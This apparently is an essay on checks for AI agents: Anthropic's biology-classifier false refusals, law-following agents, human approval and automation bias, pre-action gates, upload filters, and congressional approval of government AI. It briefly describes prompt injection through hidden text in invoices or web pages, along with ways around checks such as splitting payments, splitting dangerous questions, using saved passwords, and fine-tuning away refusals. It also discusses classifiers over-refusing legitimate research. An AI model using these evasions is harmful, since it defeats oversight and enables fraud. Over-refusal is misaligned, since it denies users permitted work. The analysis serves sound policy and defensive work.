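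These low error rates depend on what Anthropic asked the classifier to block. When it launched the more capable Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that such interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

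In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut these interventions by about 85 percent in its tests. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the service still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. A classifier usually can't determine who is asking a question about venom or why.

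A company can also reduce false refusals by changing its rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model's hacking safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless requests, partly because Anthropic now lets users look for software flaws with the model, though not write exploits. That part of the improvement comes from accepting more risk, not from a more accurate classifier.

Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument when the model is hosted, because a crude filter let most users have the model while the company worked on a better filter.

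### Agents that refuse to break the law

A classifier that looks for weapons recipes will miss most crimes. Suppose a manager tells Larch to delete last year's invoices. Deleting them is routine unless a tax inspector has just asked to see them. If Larch has read the inspector's email, it has enough information to recognize that the deletion would be illegal.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing agents that are loyal to the person they work for but refuse to obey illegal orders or use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, and that future agents could also consult a lawyer in hard cases.

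They most want to apply this to governments, because officials and agencies have legal immunities that often make lawsuits a weak deterrent. An agent would need a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before a government could use it in a high-stakes role. This would be a form of licensing for a particular use of AI, and it would have the usual problems of tests before release.

The evidence that models know the law is stronger than the evidence that they obey it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022. But exams don't test whether an agent will obey the law when breaking it is the easiest way to finish a task.

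Someone also has to decide which law the agent should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices, including the country, the areas of law, the method of interpretation and how certain the agent must be. Suppose a user in France asks Larch, which is running on a server in Virginia, to publish an accusation about a politician in Singapore. The three countries have different defamation rules, and lawyers could disagree about which apply.

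Workshop participants also worried about enforcing every law perfectly. People put up with strict traffic laws partly because the police don't fine every driver who goes slightly too fast. An agent that never broke a rule would apply even laws that officials rarely enforce, perhaps far more aggressively than legislators intended. It might also discriminate. For example, if it had learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman.

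Many offenses depend on what somebody knew or intended. Sending a false invoice is usually fraud only if the sender knows it is false, so Larch would have to judge whether its user was lying. Much harmful behavior is also legal, which is why Kolt and colleagues describe following the law as a lower bound on good behavior.

An attacker may get around an agent's internal safeguards, such as refusing illegal acts, by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. So for serious acts, it makes sense to add a check that doesn't rely on the agent's judgment.

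### Asking a person to approve

The simplest check is to have a person approve each important action. This works well only if the person notices errors, and there is good evidence that people often don't.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 percent. These were specialists looking at the scans themselves. A manager who sees only Larch's one-line summary of a payment has less chance of spotting a mistake, although checking an invoice may be easier than reading a scan.

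Frequent requests for approval make the problem worse. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often right, but people who dismiss alerts all day can easily dismiss a serious one. If a clerk is asked to approve 300 of Larch's payments a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk will see a wrong payment only about once every three days.

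A company can make approvers more likely to catch mistakes by asking for approval only when an act is large or hard to reverse, and by showing them the original invoice as well as Larch's recommendation. It can also test its approvers, as airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to scans. For some uses of AI to identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify the match separately. A second check helps most when the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

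### Holding an act until it passes

Approval also has to control whether the action happens. If Larch can send a payment without the manager clicking "approve", the button is useless. Das (2026), in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, proposes a gate that prevents an act from taking effect until a separate system has validated it. The document is one independent inventor's Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an adopted standard.

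Suppose a company uses Larch to pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives for €12,000. With a gate like the one Das describes, the payment would go through four steps:

1. Larch prepares the exact payment, including the amount, the account and the purpose. It cannot send the money, because it does not have the bank credentials.
2. A separate program checks the payment against the company's rules. The recipient must be on an approved list, and a manager must approve anything above €10,000.
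3. The manager approves this exact payment. The program then issues a single-use permission tied to a code calculated from the payment's details.
4. Another program, at the connection to the bank, recalculates the code. If it matches and the permission is still valid, the program sends the payment and marks the permission as used.

If hidden text in the invoice gets Larch to change the account number after the manager's approval, the code no longer matches and the gate holds the payment, even though the attacker fooled the model. By default, the gate also holds a payment when something is missing or unclear, such as an expired approval.

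But suppose a fraudster posing as the supplier emailed the company a week earlier, and a clerk added the fraudster's account to the approved list. The payment now passes every step, because the gate can verify that the account is on the list but not that it belongs to the supplier.

This difficulty is more acute with images. Das gives the example of a rule that AI-generated images must be labelled before publication. The gate checks that the label is present, that it belongs to the image and that the destination is correct. If a student uses Larch to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and tries to post it, the gate lets it through as long as it has the right label.

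The gate needs a different rule to stop the picture, such as one against sexual images of real people who have not consented. A classifier can usually recognize nudity, but nothing in the file shows whether the person is real or has consented. The gate could require a signed consent form for every nude image, which would stop the student unless he forged one. This rule would also block a medical illustration or a painting of someone who never existed, unless it made exceptions. A person or another system would then have to decide when those exceptions applied.

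Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes the related proposal that an act should go ahead only if it meets every required condition, however well it scores on the others. Lavi's example is a platform that uses AI to suspend accounts. Suppose the platform scores each account from 0 to 1 on four signs of abuse and suspends any account that averages more than 0.8. An account that scores 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 averages 0.85, so the platform suspends it, even though nobody has checked whether a hacker had taken it over. Under Lavi's rule, the platform could not suspend the account without that check, whatever the average, and would have to investigate or ask for more information.

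Lavi proves that a weighted score cannot guarantee that an act meets every condition unless its designers turn the score into a list of strict requirements. The proof is simple but useful, because many systems rely on scores. Consent to a nude image should be a strict requirement, since no amount of confidence about other matters can replace it.

### Somebody else has to make the judgment

Neither proposal explains how to decide whether an act is right. Das leaves the responsible legal, regulatory or organizational authority to determine what the law requires, and the gate enforces the result. Lavi leaves people who know the field to set the conditions. A gate can therefore make a rule much harder to break, whether the rule is good or bad.

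This matters less for payments, where companies already have limits, approved suppliers and people responsible for them. It matters more when the law depends on context. The same photograph may be lawful in a news report but unlawful in an advertisement, and a judge might need a week of evidence to decide whether an insulting image is satire or defamation. A program that checks outputs before release has to decide in seconds. If it holds everything that is legally uncertain, it will stop a lot of lawful speech.

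Each added check also increases the number of good actions that are wrongly stopped. Suppose an action has to pass ten independent checks, and each one wrongly stops 1 percent of good actions. Together they stop 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, of good actions. A company whose agent makes 2,000 good payments a day would have about 190 to sort out by hand. At five minutes each, that is 16 hours of work, and the people doing it would be tempted to approve everything. Using fewer checks would reduce false refusals but let more bad payments through.

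Das expects the automatic part of the check to be quick because people can do the slow work of interpreting the law beforehand, but doesn't promise a specific speed. The available demonstration uses invented data and isn't meant for real use, so it provides little evidence about speed or error rates in practice. Human approval can take much longer, and holding back an action isn't always the safer choice. If Larch tries to close a leaking gas valve and the gate blocks the command because a sensor reading is out of date, the delay could cause an explosion. The designers would need to decide in advance what should happen to the valve when information is incomplete.

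### Ways around the gate

A gate checks only the actions that pass through it. If Larch can also reach the bank with an old password saved on the company's server, it can bypass the four steps. Attackers may also target the gate itself, and anyone who can change its rules can make it approve whatever they like.

An agent can also split one act into several smaller ones. If payments above €10,000 need approval, three payments of €4,000 may pass without it. The company can limit the daily total as well, but then the gate needs a record of earlier payments and a way to tell which ones belong together. An attacker can get past a classifier in the same way, by breaking a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces.

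The largest gap is the downloaded copy, because someone who runs Larch at home can leave out the classifier and the gate, remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and approve every action personally. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a law could forbid people from knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't follow the law, but the police would have trouble finding such a model on a private computer.

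A check still works if somebody other than the user controls it. The recipient, such as a bank or a publishing service, can run Das's gate without knowing which model produced the action, or whether a model was involved.

| What a downloaded Larch does | Who could still check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money | The bank | Payments that look normal, or go by a route outside the banks |
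| Posts an image in public | The platform | Sites that do not want to check |
| Emails an image to one person | The recipient's email service | New images, and messages it cannot read |
| Deletes a company's records | The company that owns the database | Access through stolen passwords |
| Explains how to make a toxin | Nobody | Everything |

In the last case, only the person who asked for the output receives it. Chemical suppliers might notice a suspicious order later, but nobody can check the explanation itself. So checking outputs and actions before they take effect can replace some review of open-weight models when the danger comes from payments or public posts, but not when it comes from what the user learns.

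### Filtering uploads or removing them on request

The European Union and the United States have both made platforms responsible for some harmful uploads. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform can be liable for what its users upload unless it has made its best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down this rule, arguing that it forced platforms to use automatic filters.

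In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that large platforms had to check uploads beforehand and that this limited freedom of expression, but it upheld the law because it contained enough safeguards. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate the right to free expression. Copyright owners must first supply information about their works, and users must have a way to complain when a platform blocks something lawful, such as a parody. A platform also cannot be required to block material if it would have to assess independently whether the material was unlawful.

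The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including realistic AI-made fakes, and mainly applies after publication. It criminalizes knowingly publishing such an image of an identifiable person without consent, with some exceptions. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about.

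Suppose the student posts the fake picture at 8 p.m. on Friday, and the classmate sends a valid removal request at noon on Saturday. The platform can wait until noon on Monday, 64 hours after the picture appeared, and still meet its deadline. By then the whole school may have seen it, and that harm is permanent. If the student emails the picture to a friend instead, the removal rule doesn't apply, because the Act does not cover email services.

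A filter could have stopped the picture on Friday, but the platform would have had to judge for itself whether the picture showed a real person who had not consented. Copyright filters usually compare an upload with known files, and a new fake doesn't match any. The Court's decision was about copyright, but the same reasoning would make it hard to require platforms to judge consent for every upload. It would be much easier to defend a rule that platforms must block copies of a picture once its victim has reported it.

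Removal on request can also go wrong. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted an image to contest its removal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so someone could send a false request to get rid of an embarrassing news photograph. But the platform can restore a photograph it removed by mistake, while it can't make people forget a fake nude they have seen. That is a good reason for a filter that blocks fake nudes to accept more mistakes than a copyright filter should, provided that people can appeal quickly.

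The earliest place to stop a fake nude of a real person is the tool that makes it. A hosted image tool can block all requests to undress someone in a photograph, without checking whether that person consented. This would prevent some harmless uses, but far fewer than a ban on all nudity across a large platform.

### Asking the legislature before a government uses AI

When a government uses AI against someone, the harm can be just as hard to repair, and the courts may offer less help. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that combines mortgage applications, security camera footage and purchased data, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends whom to prosecute. A government could use it against its opponents and leave its friends alone. Each case might be lawful on its own, so an agent that refused only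 illegal acts might comply. Defendants also rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a few especially sensitive areas of government, such as domestic intelligence and criminal investigation. Agencies could still develop and test systems, and Congress could approve low-risk kinds of systems in advance. For anything else, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people who would operate it. Congress could negotiate changes before voting on a law to permit that use. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system could face civil and criminal penalties.

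This review is modeled on the Senate's power to approve senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters as much as the choice of the person in charge. Human employees can refuse an improper order or leak it to the press, but an obedient AI system might do neither.

One objection is that Congress is slow, divided and short of technical knowledge. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that legislatures often lack access to parts of government where much of the work is secret. AI companies can't make up for this, since their government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. O'Keefe accepts much of this and proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for each party and some for both.

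If Congress failed to vote, the ban would stay in place, so gridlock would block good systems along with bad ones. Approved systems would also need frequent updates. O'Keefe would let Congress permit some changes in advance, such as security fixes, while forbidding new and riskier uses. Passing the ban would be harder still, because a president would have to sign a law limiting presidential power, or Congress would have to override a veto. A Congress controlled by the president's party might also approve any system it received.

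Even a careful vote would cover only the system as a whole. Congress would not see the thousands of people the system later flagged, so a judge would still have to decide on each warrant. A judge who received hundreds of well-written applications a day, nearly all of them sound, would be much like the clerk approving Larch's payments.
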